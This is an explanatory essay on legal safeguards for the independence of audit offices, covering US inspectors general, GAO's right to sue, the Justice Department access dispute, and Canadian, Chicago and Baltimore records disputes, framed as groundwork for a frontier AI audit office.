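# Legal Safeguards for the Independence of Audit Offices, and What a Frontier AI Audit Office Would Need

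## Audit offices and what they need from the bodies they audit

An audit office is a body set up by law to examine another body's conduct, spending or compliance with rules, and to report what it finds. The audited body may be a ministry, a city government or a company. Audit work ranges from reviewing a whole program to investigating one employee. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) gives examples from the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, who audited patients' waiting times at several facilities in one regional network, inspected access to care at a single facility in Alaska, and investigated staff at a medical center in North Carolina for allegedly manipulating waiting times to meet scheduling goals.

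A US inspector general can recommend changes but cannot order them. *Searching for Fraud, Waste, Abuse, and Mismanagement* (Johnson and Newcomer, 2019) explains that agencies must respond to the recommendations but are not legally required to accept them, and that the Department of Justice decides whether to prosecute anyone an inspector general has investigated. Some national audit offices can also impose sanctions. Most audit work, though, produces only a report, which is of little use to a legislature or the public if the audited body could have shaped it.

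### Three forms of audit office

A supreme audit institution is a country's highest public audit office, normally outside the executive. In the United States this is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an agency in the legislative branch. The International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI) adopted its two main statements of principle in Lima in 1977 and Mexico City in 2007, and later published them together as *Lima Declaration Mexico Declaration*. The Lima text classes supreme audit institutions as external auditors, which are not part of the organizations they audit. An internal audit unit belongs to a department and is necessarily subordinate to the department's head. Supreme audit institutions traditionally check whether accounts are legal and regular. They also carry out performance audits to check whether the government used its resources economically and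 got results.

An inspector general heads an office that audits and investigates the government body in which it sits. US federal agencies have such offices, as do some cities. On the Lima classification this looks like internal audit, but federal law also requires the inspector general to report to Congress. Johnson and Newcomer report that people in the field call this position "walking the barbed wire fence." According to GAO's *Inspectors General* (2020), the agency head generally supervises the inspector general but cannot stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena (a formal demand for documents or testimony that a court can enforce), apart from limited exceptions for national security and law enforcement. The agency head must also pass the inspector general's twice-yearly report to Congress within 30 days, and may add comments but may not alter it.

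Private auditors do similar work for a fee, and their access to the client's records often rests on a contract. GAO's *Independence*, part of the US government auditing standards, distinguishes the party that requests an audit from the party responsible for the matter under audit. When a legislature orders an audit of an agency, the auditor must be independent of the agency but not necessarily of the legislature. When a company hires its own auditor, the two parties are the same. GAO's examples of threats to independence include undue dependence on income from one audited body, job negotiations between that body and a member of the audit team, and the threat of replacement after a disagreement over a report. GAO wrote its standards for audits of government programs, not of companies' private business, but a company that pays its auditor and can replace it creates the same pressures.

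### The inspectors general of the US government

Before 1978, some federal agencies had audit and investigative units. Congress created an "Inspector General and Comptroller" for the State Department in 1959, and the Kennedy Administration added an inspector general for Agriculture in 1962. The lasting model came from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where congressional investigators found widespread inefficiency and mismanagement in its programs and weaknesses in its audit and investigative units. A House committee recommended that the department put all those units under one official who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programs. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in 1976, included an inspector general in the new Department of Energy in 1977, and extended the model through the Inspector General Act of 1978, which initially covered 12 offices.

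The Senate committee that reported on the bill wanted to remove "the inherent conflict of interest" that arises when the person whose programs are under audit also has authority over the auditors. The Act removed this conflict only in part, because it left inspectors general under the general supervision of their agency heads. It also required them to keep both the agency head and Congress informed of serious problems. The committee saw that this requirement could set inspectors general against their agency heads, but judged that the likely benefits far outweighed the risk. Congress has since amended the Act substantially in 1988, 2008, 2016 and 2022, largely to add offices and strengthen their independence, which suggests that the original protections left gaps.

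The Congressional Research Service counted 70 statutory inspectors general in July 2026.

| Type | Number | Who appoints them | Where they sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishment | 33 | The President, with Senate consent | Cabinet departments and larger agencies |
| Designated federal entity | 30 | The head or governing board of the entity | Mostly smaller bodies, such as the Peace Corps and the Federal Trade Commission |
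| Other permanent | 7 | The President, with Senate consent, for two; the agency head for five | The CIA and the intelligence community; five agencies in the legislative branch, GAO among them |

Congress has also created temporary special inspectors general for particular programs, such as the reconstruction of Afghanistan, but none is operating now. Half of the 70 are therefore appointed by the leadership of the body they audit.

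The inspectors general's offices had a combined staff of over 13,000 and a combined budget of $2.7 billion in 2016, according to Johnson and Newcomer. Their own council claimed $54.6 billion in potential savings and recoveries for fiscal year 2017. Johnson and Newcomer warn that such measures may overstate some of the offices' effects and miss others that are hard to count.

### What independence means

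INTOSAI's Lima Declaration states that a supreme audit institution can work objectively and effectively only if it is independent of the audited body and protected against outside influence. A state institution cannot be absolutely independent, because it is part of the state, so the declaration calls for the "functional and organisational independence" that the work requires. This independence must cover both the institution and the people who make its decisions, and the constitution should regulate their removal. The declaration also says that the institution should be able to apply for funds directly to whoever decides the national budget, and to spend its allotment as it sees fit.

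The Mexico Declaration turned this into eight principles:

1. a legal framework that operates in fact as well as on paper;
2. independent heads with secure tenure and legal immunity for the normal discharge of their duties;
3. a broad mandate and full discretion in carrying it out;
4. unrestricted access to information;
5. a right and a duty to report;
6. freedom to decide the content and timing of reports and to publish them;
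7. effective follow-up of recommendations;
8. financial and administrative autonomy, with adequate resources.

The members acknowledged in 2007 that no supreme audit institution met all of the detailed provisions under these headings. In December 2011 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution encouraging governments to apply both declarations (INTOSAI, 2013). Auditors wrote both, so the declarations are good evidence of what practitioners think they need, but much weaker evidence that each item on the list improves audits.

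The US standards, which federal inspectors general must follow in their audits, start with the individual auditor. GAO requires independence of mind, which means the auditor can work without influences that compromise professional judgment. It also requires independence in appearance, which means no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or skepticism had been compromised. Auditors must look for threats to either kind of independence, judge how serious they are, and apply safeguards until such an outsider would probably accept the auditor as independent. Some threats are personal, such as a financial interest, a family tie or a firm belief about the program. Others come from outside, such as cuts to the office's funds, interference with pay and promotion, unreasonable deadlines, or a power to overrule a report's conclusions.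 GAO also recognizes a structural threat, which exists when auditors work under the people they audit.

An office in that position can still qualify as structurally independent if the law protects it. The protections GAO named in 2020 include a ban on interfering with the office's reports or with the start, scope, timing and completion of its audits, regular reporting to a legislature, sole authority over the office's personnel, and a duty to tell the legislature why the head of the office lost the post. GAO judged that the 1978 Act, as amended, contained the necessary protections, "if its provisions are appropriately implemented." That condition separates independence in law, which the statute grants, from independence in practice, which depends on what the office can do when the audited body resists.

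The Congressional Research Service finds no standard definition of independence for inspectors general. It quotes GAO's 1989 observation that independence is largely "a state of mind of the auditor" and that outsiders cannot easily assess it. If GAO is right, a legislature cannot create independence directly and can only change the auditor's circumstances, such as who may withhold a file or dismiss the head of the office.

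Independence differs from competence. An office free of outside influence may employ nobody who understands the systems it audits, and a skilled team may work for a manager who edits its findings. INTOSAI's Lima Declaration covers staff qualifications in a separate part, and the US standards cover competence in a separate chapter. Impartiality is more closely related to independence. In GAO's *Ethical Principles*, objectivity includes independence, an impartial attitude, intellectual honesty and freedom from conflicts of interest. GAO also counts bias among the threats to independence, so the standards do not fully separate independence from impartiality. The distinction is still useful, because an auditor whom nobody can dismiss may be prejudiced, and the remedies differ. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* gives the example of an auditor enrolled in a federal loan program, who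 should not audit that program. Reassigning that auditor solves the problem without changing the office's legal position.

### What an office needs

An audit office needs evidence from the audited body's files, computer systems and employees, even when management would prefer that the audit not be finished. INTOSAI's members ask for "timely, unfettered, direct, and free access" to this evidence. A law can give auditors a right to see the records and some means of enforcing that right, but it cannot sensibly give them custody, since the audited body needs the records for its daily work.

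If management refuses on legal grounds, the office needs legal advice on whether the refusal is sound. An adviser from the audited body's legal department would be working for both sides of the dispute. Neither INTOSAI declaration mentions the office's lawyers, perhaps because an institution outside the executive can assume it will have its own. US inspectors general were less sure of having them, and Congress added access to independent legal counsel only in 2008, thirty years after the original Inspector General Act.

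The office also needs staff whose careers do not depend on the people they examine, and the power to sign its own contracts. The Lima Declaration allows audit offices to use outside experts when their staff lack a special skill, but an office that must send each contract through the audited body's purchasing department can wait a long time for its expert. An office may also depend on the audited body for its funding. Inspectors general in the larger US agencies have their own appropriations accounts, but those in designated federal entities draw on the entity's account, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this may leave their funds more open to reallocation.

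Finally, the head of the office needs some job security. In a hypothetical case that GAO used in 2020, an acting inspector general fears being dismissed if management dislikes a report, and that fear impairs the inspector general's judgment.

These needs depend on one another. A right to records is hard to enforce without a lawyer, and a generous budget does little for an office that cannot hire. An audited body that controls only one of them may therefore be able to stall an audit. How much the audited body controls varies among the three forms of audit office. A supreme audit institution gets its money and powers mainly from the legislature, but the executive still holds the records. An inspector general may depend on the host agency for nearly everything, unless a statute provides otherwise. A private audit firm has its own employees and lawyers, but the client controls access, the fee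 and whether the firm is hired again.

### The argument for legal safeguards

The case for putting protections into a statute rests on four premises:

1. An audit office needs records, lawyers, staff, contracts, money and a secure head to do its work.
2. The audited body gains by withholding these things when the findings would hurt it.
3. A statute can move control of them away from the audited body.
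4. The new division of control holds when the audited body resists.

The need for these things is the least disputed part, and the professional standards support most of the list. The claim about the audited body's interest needs some care, because managers often want audits. Johnson and Newcomer start by observing that businesses, foundations and agencies all try to discourage fraud and waste. An agency head has good reason to help an inspector general catch a dishonest contractor, but management's interests diverge from the auditor's when the findings concern management's own decisions. Good cooperation on routine audits is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in an audit that threatened the leadership, which is the situation the safeguards are meant for.

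A statute that takes control away from the audited agency still leaves it with someone. A separate budget account, for example, takes the audit office's money out of the agency's control but leaves it under the control of the legislature and the budget authorities, who may have their own reasons to underfund the office. The transfer may also fail under pressure if nobody can enforce it. The following sections look at what happened when audited bodies resisted, to test whether statutes can move control and whether it stays moved.

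The opposing worry is that an office free of all control can abuse its powers, which are considerable. Federal inspectors general can issue subpoenas, and in 2002 Congress authorized some of their offices to carry firearms, make arrests without a warrant and execute search warrants. An inspector general who is careless or holds a grudge can harm people who have done nothing wrong. The same worry appears in the debate over whether Presidents and agency heads should need cause to remove an inspector general. Supporters say this would prevent political dismissals, while opponents fear it would keep poor performers in their posts.

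US law places several checks on inspectors general. Their offices review one another's compliance with professional standards, and allegations against inspectors general go to an Integrity Committee made up of four inspectors general, an FBI representative and the director of the Office of Government Ethics. The Project on Government Oversight, an advocacy group, has argued that the peer reviews do not evaluate the quality or effectiveness of an office's work. The Congressional Research Service describes continuing disputes over whether the committee's procedures are fair and open enough, and in May 2026 GAO recommended changes to them.

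This worry is a good reason to hold audit offices accountable, but not necessarily to the bodies they audit. Under GAO's own list of protections, the audited body cannot interfere with the scope, timing or findings of an audit, but the office's head can still be removed if the legislature is told the reasons. On that model, the office answers to legislators and peers for its conduct, and the managers under audit cannot use its accountability to stop an audit in progress.

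## The right to see records and the means to enforce it

An auditor can get an audited body's records in two ways. Under a right to records, the auditor asks for them and the body's staff find them and hand over copies. With direct access to systems, the auditor logs in and searches without the staff's help. Direct access matters most when management dislikes an audit, because staff who run the search learn what the auditor is looking for and can delay, redact or overlook things. If the body refuses either kind of access, the office needs a way to compel it, such as a court order that carries penalties.

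A legislature can grant a very broad right to records but little direct access to them and little power to compel disclosure. US federal law on inspectors general comes close to this.

### What federal law gives inspectors general

An inspector general's main powers are in section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, which grants "timely access to all records" and other materials available to the agency, including those it did not create. The materials must relate to programs and operations for which the inspector general is responsible. Another law can limit this right only if Congress wrote it to expressly mention the inspector general and restrict the access. Grand jury records follow a separate procedure.

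Section 406 does not mention accounts or log-ins, so an agency could argue that copies are enough. It does make some data analysis easier, because inspectors general have been exempt since 2016 from the federal restrictions on matching computerized records across agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. They still have to obtain the data before they can match it.

Inspectors general can also subpoena documents, data and physical objects from a contractor or a grant recipient. They cannot use this power, their strongest, on the agencies they audit, because section 406 requires "procedures other than subpoenas" for federal agencies.

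The subpoena power does not extend to testimony either. *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, given to a Senate committee, describes the results. The former president of USA Gymnastics refused a follow-up interview when Horowitz's office reviewed how the FBI had handled allegations against Larry Nassar, the organization's doctor. Former Attorney General Jeff Sessions did not agree to an interview about the department's "zero tolerance" immigration policy. Employees under investigation can also avoid questions by resigning. In 2009, Congress gave the Defense Department's inspector general the power to compel testimony from former employees and outsiders. Horowitz wanted all inspectors general to have the same power, with a panel of inspectors general approving each use.

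Section 406 also requires the head of any federal agency to provide information or assistance that an inspector general requests, but only as far as is practicable and consistent with existing statutory restrictions and the agency's own regulations. An inspector general therefore has a much weaker claim to another agency's files than to those of the host agency.

If someone unreasonably refuses a request, the inspector general must report this to the head of the host agency without delay. Under a change Congress made in 2022, the inspector general must also notify the appropriate congressional committees if the material has not arrived 30 days after that report. CIGIE's *The Inspectors General* (2014), a guide by the inspectors general's own council, states that refusals must also appear in the office's twice-yearly report. Section 406 does not authorize a lawsuit against the agency head,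 so an inspector general whose own agency refuses must persuade either its leadership or Congress.

### When an agency head may stop an audit

Some agency heads can lawfully stop an audit. In 2014 CIGIE counted seven agencies whose heads had this power: Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, the Treasury, the Postal Service, the Federal Reserve Board and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The legal exceptions that allow this cover national security, law enforcement and information that could move markets. Separate laws cover the intelligence agencies.

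The Justice Department's version, in section 413 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, is among the broader ones. It puts the inspector general under the Attorney General's "authority, direction, and control" in any audit that requires sensitive information about current investigations or court proceedings, undercover operations, confidential sources, intelligence, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The Attorney General may stop such an audit to prevent disclosure of this information or significant harm to the national interest. Much of the department's work is investigations and court cases, so these categories cover a large part of what an auditor might examine.

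An Attorney General who uses this power to block an audit must give the inspector general written reasons, and the inspector general must send a copy to congressional committees within 30 days. This disclosure is an effective check only if the formal power is the only way to refuse the inspector general, and the Justice Department had other ways.

### The Justice Department dispute

The FBI had for years given the inspector general unfettered access to some of its most sensitive records, according to Danielle Brian's *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on All Means All*. The *Prepared Statement by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa*, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, says this changed in 2010, after the inspector general exposed the FBI's misuse of "exigent letters" to get telephone records without the usual legal process. The FBI then claimed a right to refuse information in more than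 a dozen categories. Grassley and Brian were both critics of the bureau, and the timing does not prove a motive. The FBI's lawyers gave legal reasons for the refusals, which later persuaded the Justice Department's own legal office.

The dispute was mainly about grand jury material, the contents of wiretaps, and consumer credit information that the FBI had obtained through national security letters, which are written demands used in intelligence and counterterrorism cases. According to *Access to Justice?* (2014), the record of a House Judiciary Committee hearing, Horowitz testified that the FBI and some other parts of the department had refused his office's requests for such records, and that the refusals had significantly impeded several reviews. The Attorney General or the deputy then granted permission each time, on the ground that the review would assist them.

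Horowitz was grateful for the permission but objected to needing it, because the leaders of the audited body were deciding what the auditor could see, and their successors might decide differently. He also pointed out that the department gave the same kinds of record without objection to its Office of Professional Responsibility, which lacked the inspector general's statutory independence. The trouble extended beyond secret material, and in two audits his staff struggled to get even organizational charts on time. In August 2014, 47 of the 72 statutory inspectors general signed a letter of protest to Congress, although not all of them had met such barriers themselves.

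The Department of Justice (2015) gave the Senate a different account, saying it knew of no occasion on which the inspector general had sought records in the three categories and not received them. Over the previous year, the FBI had supplied nearly 400,000 pages and 136,000 emails in response to 118 requests and assigned almost a dozen people to the work. The FBI was still processing 1,325 email attachments from one request.

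These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the department was describing what the inspector general eventually received, while Horowitz was complaining about the delay and about who decided. The department's assurance also covered only the three categories. Emptywheel's *FBI's 5-Year Effort to Avoid Inspector General Scrutiny* quotes Horowitz telling senators in August 2015 that his office had just received FBI records with redactions made on other grounds. The records were for a review of the bureau's use of bulk telephone data, where an auditor would particularly want the unredacted file.

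#### The 2015 legal opinion

In May 2014 the Deputy Attorney General asked the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies treat as binding, to settle the question. An earlier request, from 2011, had been withdrawn. The office answered in July 2015 with *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information*.

Officials faced a real difficulty because the Inspector General Act gave inspectors general a right to "all records," while three other laws prohibited officials from disclosing wiretap contents, grand jury matters and the credit information, with narrow exceptions. An official who guessed wrong risked discipline, civil damages, contempt of court or, in some cases, prosecution.

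The Office of Legal Counsel first examined the exceptions and found that they allowed a good deal of disclosure. Under its reading, officials could share wiretap contents when this would help with law enforcement duties, including the leadership's supervision of law enforcement. A government attorney could release grand jury material on similar grounds, and the FBI could share credit information that would help in approving, conducting or supervising counterintelligence investigations. The exceptions covered most of the inspector general's investigations, but generally not routine financial audits or reviews of the department's civil work.

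For the remaining cases, the office had to decide which law prevailed. It applied a rule of interpretation that a general right of access does not override a specific, carefully drawn secrecy law unless Congress has clearly said so. The office thought the word "all" was not clear enough, and the history of the 1978 Act suggested Congress had expected secrecy laws to limit inspectors general.

On the day the opinion was published, the inspector general's office argued in *DOJ OIG Releases Statement Regarding OLC's July 23, 2015 Opinion* (2015) that Congress "meant what it said" and that the office would now need the department's permission to see important files. The department answered that this was overstated, because any qualified official could hand over wiretap or credit records directly and many prosecutors could approve the release of grand jury material. Both were partly right, since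 the department's leadership no longer had to approve every disclosure, but officials of the audited department still had to judge whether each audit qualified.

The opinion also changed the basis for the inspector general's access to these records, which now depended largely on whether an audit would help the department enforce the law or supervise its own work. That is an odd basis for an office that also reports to Congress, because its most useful audits may be ones the department's leaders would rather not have. The lawyers who interpreted the inspector general's rights worked for the department under audit. Their reasoning may have been sound, but the inspector general could not challenge it in court.

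#### How Congress answered

Congress had already tried to secure access through a rider (a condition attached to a spending law) for fiscal year 2015. The rider barred the Justice Department from using its funds to withhold records from the inspector general, except as the Inspector General Act expressly provided. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that this sped up access from some parts of the department but the FBI refused to comply. The Office of Legal Counsel held that the rider, too, was not clear enough to override the secrecy laws.

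A more explicit rider for fiscal year 2016 succeeded. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* concluded that the Justice Department "may (and must) disregard" the limits in the three laws for the rest of that fiscal year.

Congress made the change permanent in December 2016 with the *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016*. The Act added the word "timely" and the rule that only a law expressly naming the inspector general can limit access. An agency now has to find such a law to restrict access, whereas previously the inspector general had to show that Congress meant to override a particular secrecy law.

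The Act was only a partial victory for inspectors general. The Attorney General's power in the U.S. Code (2013) covered audits, investigations and subpoenas, and the current version also covers access to information. Section 421 of title 5 of the U.S. Code gave the Energy Secretary a new power to bar that department's inspector general from certain nuclear and intelligence material on national security grounds. The Secretary must explain the decision to the inspector general in writing within seven days, and the inspector general then has 30 days to inform Congress.

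### GAO's right to sue

GAO has something inspectors general lack, which is a procedure that ends in court. Section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code sets it out:

1. GAO sends the agency head a written request that states its legal authority and its reason for wanting the record. The agency head has 20 days to respond, and must describe anything withheld and explain why.
2. If GAO still cannot inspect the record, it may file a report with the President, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress.
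3. After another 20 days, GAO may sue the agency head in the federal district court in Washington, through a lawyer of its own choosing.

GAO cannot sue over records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or over records that a statute specifically exempts. The President or the budget director can also block a suit by certifying that the record falls under the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement, and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. They may not delegate this decision, and they must give full reasons in the certificate.

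The main test of the procedure was *Walker v. Cheney* (2002). In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney led a group that drew up the administration's energy policy, and two Democratic members of the House asked GAO to find out whom the group had met and what it had spent. Cheney refused to provide much of the information. David Walker, the Comptroller General and head of GAO, followed the required steps and sued in February 2002. Neither the President nor the budget director had issued a certificate that would have blocked the suit.

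Judge John Bates dismissed the case that December without deciding whether GAO had a right to the records. A statute authorized Walker, as Comptroller General, to sue, but the Constitution requires a plaintiff in federal court to have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court can remedy. Bates found that Walker had suffered no such injury himself. Walker was acting for Congress, but neither chamber had authorized the suit and no committee had subpoenaed the records. GAO did not appeal.

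Congress responded with the GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017. The Act authorizes the Comptroller General to obtain the records that GAO's work requires, including by suing for them, and requires courts to treat this authorization as continuing until Congress repeals it. This resolves the objection that Congress had not backed the suit. It may not resolve the objection about injury, which a future defendant could still raise, because Congress cannot waive a constitutional requirement by statute.

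### The remedy left to Parliament in Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada faced a similar problem in *Canada (Auditor General) v. Canada (Minister of Energy, Mines and Resources)* (1989). The state oil company, Petro-Canada, had bought Petrofina Canada in 1981, and Auditor General Kenneth Dye wanted to know whether the public had received value for money. The company, ministers and the cabinet refused him the papers he needed. The Auditor General Act entitled him to free access to information relating to his responsibilities. The trial court ruled in his favor, but the Federal Court of Appeal reversed the decision.

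The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the reversal. Chief Justice Brian Dickson noted that the Act required the Auditor General to report each year to the House of Commons on whether he had received all the information he needed. Dickson considered this the remedy Parliament had chosen, and an adequate one. If the House thought the Auditor General should have the papers, it could press the government for them.

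A government with a majority in the House can usually stop the House from pressing for the records. Dickson acknowledged this but held that courts could not take it into account. His position is defensible in constitutional law, because an auditor who works for Parliament should perhaps not ask judges to settle Parliament's disputes. But it left the government's supporters to decide whether the government had to cooperate with the audit. The judgment also shows that the word "entitled" in a statute does not guarantee a judicial remedy, particularly where the same statute provides another remedy.

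### Whether a broad right is enough

The best evidence that a broad right to see records can be enough comes from the Justice Department. Congress extended the Inspector General Act to the department in 1988, and Horowitz understood from his predecessors that, before 2010, no part of the department had claimed the power to decide what was relevant to a review. The right apparently worked for about two decades without a lawsuit to enforce it. Clearer wording also changed the outcome in 2016, when the Office of Legal Counsel followed the new rider even though it conflicted with the position the office had taken a year earlier. A clearer law may be all that officials need if they are honestly unsure what the law requires and face penalties for a wrongful disclosure.

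But the wording was the same during the cooperation before 2010 and the refusals after it, so it cannot explain either. A permanent answer then took about six years. Conditions were also unusually favorable. Members of both parties supported the inspector general, and the Attorney General and the deputy had promised to help obtain legislation. By contrast, the requests in *Walker v. Cheney* came from members of the House minority, and Canada's Auditor General had to rely on a House the government could control. Reporting a refusal to the legislature seems to work best when the majority already wants the information.

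A right to records is also of little use in an investigation that the office's mandate does not let it open. Section 413 requires the Justice Department's inspector general to refer misconduct allegations about the legal work of department attorneys to the Office of Professional Responsibility. A department regulation let the inspector general ask the Deputy Attorney General for permission to investigate such cases, but Horowitz said that successive deputies had refused every request. One request concerned the agreement by which federal prosecutors in Florida had declined to prosecute Jeffrey Epstein.

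A right to sue helps with open refusals but does less about slow cooperation. The Canadian litigation ended eight years after the purchase that the Auditor General wanted to examine, and few audits can wait that long. Practical arrangements may do more in ordinary cases. The Justice Department reported that after the FBI moved document collection back to its Inspection Division, the bureau consistently delivered documents ahead of the requested deadlines. This is the department's own assessment, made while Congress was considering legislation against it, but it suggests that some of the delay came from how the FBI organized the work. Direct access would remove this source of delay, but whoever controls the system can withdraw access quickly, and the office would then have to argue about its rights again.

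### The case for limits

Some records should be protected even from an honest auditor. Grand jury secrecy protects witnesses and people whom prosecutors never charge. Wiretaps record callers who have done nothing wrong, and credit files contain the finances of people who may not know the FBI has seen them. Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. An audited body also needs candid legal advice, and if it shows that advice to an outsider, an opponent in a later lawsuit may argue that it has waived the privilege that kept the advice confidential.

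The inspector general argued that a privacy limit meant to protect citizens should not prevent an auditor from checking whether the FBI respected it. The history of national security letters supports this argument. An earlier review by the inspector general found serious problems with the FBI's use of them, and the department responded with closer supervision and continuing audits. The Office of Legal Counsel agreed that such a review qualified for access, but thought the FBI's internal units could provide some of the oversight in other cases. But those units are part of the FBI, and the misuse had occurred under the bureau's own supervision.

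A law can often let auditors read a secret record and still protect the secret by restricting what they do with it. Section 406 does not authorize inspectors general to publish information that other laws protect. Section 716 requires GAO to keep a record as confidential as the agency must, and GAO's employees face the same penalties for unauthorized disclosure as the agency's. A statute can also provide that showing legal advice to an audit office does not waive privilege.

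Where reading the file could itself do harm, for instance by exposing a protected witness, the law can narrow the grounds for refusal and set a deadline. Section 406 does this for grand jury records that inspectors general outside the Justice Department request. The Attorney General has 15 days to decide and must grant the request unless access would probably cause one of five harms:

- interference with a current criminal investigation or prosecution;
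- interference with an undercover operation;
- disclosure of a confidential source;
- a serious threat to national security;
- significant damage to the country's trade or economic interests.

After a refusal, the Attorney General must explain the reasons to Congress within 30 days. The last two grounds for refusal are broad. The executive also still decides whether its own claim is valid, although the Attorney General will often have less at stake than the head of the audited agency.

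Review by a judge would take the decision away from the executive and give it to someone with no stake in the findings. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a federal judge can read disputed records in private before ruling on whether an agency may withhold them from a member of the public. A similar rule for audits could require the audited body to hand over undisputed records at once and send the rest to the judge with its reasons for withholding them. However, judges may defer too readily to claims of national security and may struggle to tell which documents an audit needs.

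To use such a procedure, an audit office must be able to go to court. Baltimore's inspector general has been in a dispute with the city over records. In *Ferguson v. Patton* (2013), the Illinois Supreme Court held that Chicago's inspector general could not hire a private lawyer to enforce a subpoena against the city's law department.

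## Lawyers of the office's own

An audit office that wants to challenge a refusal needs legal advice on whether the refusal is lawful, a representative to file papers and argue before a judge, and the capacity to sue, which is the legal ability to bring a case in its own name. Legislatures often grant one of these without the others. An office with good advisers may be unable to start a case. Another may have a clear right to go to court, but the only lawyer who can appear for it works for the audited body.

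### The federal rule on legal advice

The Inspector General Reform Act of 2008 requires federal inspectors general to get legal advice from a counsel who reports to them or to another inspector general, not to the agency's general counsel. Sharing a counsel suits small offices that have too little legal work to employ their own.

The rule does not cover representation in court or the capacity to sue. Section 516 of title 28 of the U.S. Code reserves federal agencies' litigation to the Justice Department unless another law provides otherwise. An inspector general who wants a judge to enforce a subpoena against a contractor must therefore normally rely on the department's lawyers. This is especially awkward for the Justice Department's inspector general, because the department being audited would supply the lawyers. GAO, by contrast, can sue for records through a lawyer it chooses.

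Independent legal advice also has little effect if the audited body's lawyers make the final decision, as they did in the Justice Department's 2015 dispute over access.

In 1995, when the law still allowed both arrangements, GAO compared the legal services that presidentially appointed inspectors general received from agency lawyers and from their own. Most of these inspectors general had started with lawyers from the agency's general counsel and later put attorneys on their own staff, and only five still relied on the agency. GAO saw reasons to worry about agency lawyers, because senior officials in the general counsel's office could pressure them and they had to think about their careers and their relations with colleagues. But it found no indications that they were less able to provide independent legal services than the inspectors general's own attorneys.

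That result is weaker evidence for agency lawyers than it seems. Three of the five inspectors general who used them had written agreements with the general counsel covering the attorneys' responsibilities, the handling of sensitive information, and the inspector general's consent to the attorneys' selection, retention and appraisal. These three were satisfied, and said they could move the attorneys into their own offices if they came to doubt the attorneys' independence. The other two were dissatisfied and were reviewing their arrangements. The agreements and the option of moving the attorneys may explain much of the satisfaction. An inspector general may also fail to notice slightly overcautious advice. GAO's comparison therefore supports the 2008 rule as a precaution, but it does not show that inspectors general get better advice from their own lawyers.

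### Chicago's inspector general and the law department

Most federal disputes over records end inside the executive branch or in Congress. Some city inspectors general have gone to court, where they cannot avoid the question of who may represent them.

Justia's summary of the Illinois case *Ferguson v. Patton* describes how Chicago's inspector general, Joseph Ferguson, investigated the award of a city contract to a former city employee without the normal competition. Ferguson asked the city's law department for documents. The department supplied some of them with redactions, citing attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine, which protects material that lawyers prepare for litigation. He then issued a subpoena under the municipal code. When the department refused to comply, he hired private lawyers and sued for the unredacted documents.

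The trial court dismissed the case. The appellate court reversed and told the trial judge to read the unredacted documents in private and rule on the claims of privilege. It treated the conflict inside the city government as a reason for a judge to look at the documents, since the department claiming the privilege was also the one under investigation.

The Illinois Supreme Court reinstated the dismissal in 2013, so no judge examined the documents. The court accepted that the code let the inspector general investigate and issue subpoenas, but found that the inspector general had no power to hire private counsel and start enforcement proceedings in the inspector general's own name. A city ordinance had created the office, which had no legal status apart from the city. State law put the corporation counsel, who heads the law department, in charge of the city's litigation. The court recognized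 that the corporation counsel had a conflict of interest because the subpoena was addressed to that official, but no statute provided for a special counsel in such a case. The court told the inspector general to take the matter to the mayor.

A mayor who wants the facts can order the law department to cooperate, which may be quicker than a lawsuit. But this is little help when an investigation might embarrass the mayor or close allies.

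The ruling depended on the wording of Chicago's ordinance and on the absence of any law giving the office separate counsel, so it did not establish that an inspector general can never go to court. A city could avoid the same result by writing the missing powers into its law. Five years later, Baltimore had done so for some of them.

### Baltimore's inspector general and the city solicitor

Baltimore's inspector general used to work inside the city's Law Department. In November 2018 voters amended the city charter to create an independent office that can subpoena testimony and records and enforce its subpoenas "in any court of competent jurisdiction." A second amendment in 2022 let an advisory board that the mayor does not control choose the inspector general. But the charter makes the city solicitor, who heads the Law Department, the city's legal adviser and representative. It does not specify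 who represents the inspector general against the city.

For several years nobody had to answer that question, because former Law Department officials had given the office direct access to the city's servers and it could find most records itself. Baltimore Brew's *Baltimore Inspector General Cumming says she will go to court* (2026) reports that Isabel Mercedes Cumming, the inspector general, had issued only three internal subpoenas for records in eight years. All three went to the Mayor's Office of Neighborhood Safety and Engagement (MONSE), which runs anti-violence and youth programs.

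#### From redactions to a lawsuit

Accounts differ on when the city's cooperation ended. Cumming dates the change to June 2025. The Circuit Court for Baltimore City's *Decision and Order* (August 14, 2026) dates it to January 2024, when a new city solicitor arrived and the Law Department announced it would treat every request from the inspector general as one made under the Maryland Public Information Act. That law lets the public inspect government records, with many exceptions. The dates are compatible, because the 2024 announcement seems to have had its first serious effect in 2025, when the department applied the act to subpoenas Cumming had issued to MONSE in June and heavily redacted the responses.

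By then her office had published findings that were awkward for the mayor, Brandon Scott. In November 2024 it reported that MONSE and its contractors had listed fictitious employees in documents the city used to approve contracts. In October 2025 it published a report on SideStep, a MONSE program that diverts young people from the justice system. This sequence is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it, and the city had taken its legal position on the act before either report came out.

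In January 2026 the city revoked the office's direct access. The mayor's office said this was because someone had breached attorney-client privilege, according to WCBM's *Judge weighs Baltimore IG subpoena power* (2026). The city solicitor, Ebony Thompson, also refused to let Cumming hire outside lawyers. Cumming and two members of her advisory board sued the city anyway on February 24. Baltimore Brew's *Baltimore inspector general sues Baltimore mayor over records access* (2026) reports that the suit asked the court to confirm her right to enforce a January subpoena for MONSE's financial and payroll records.

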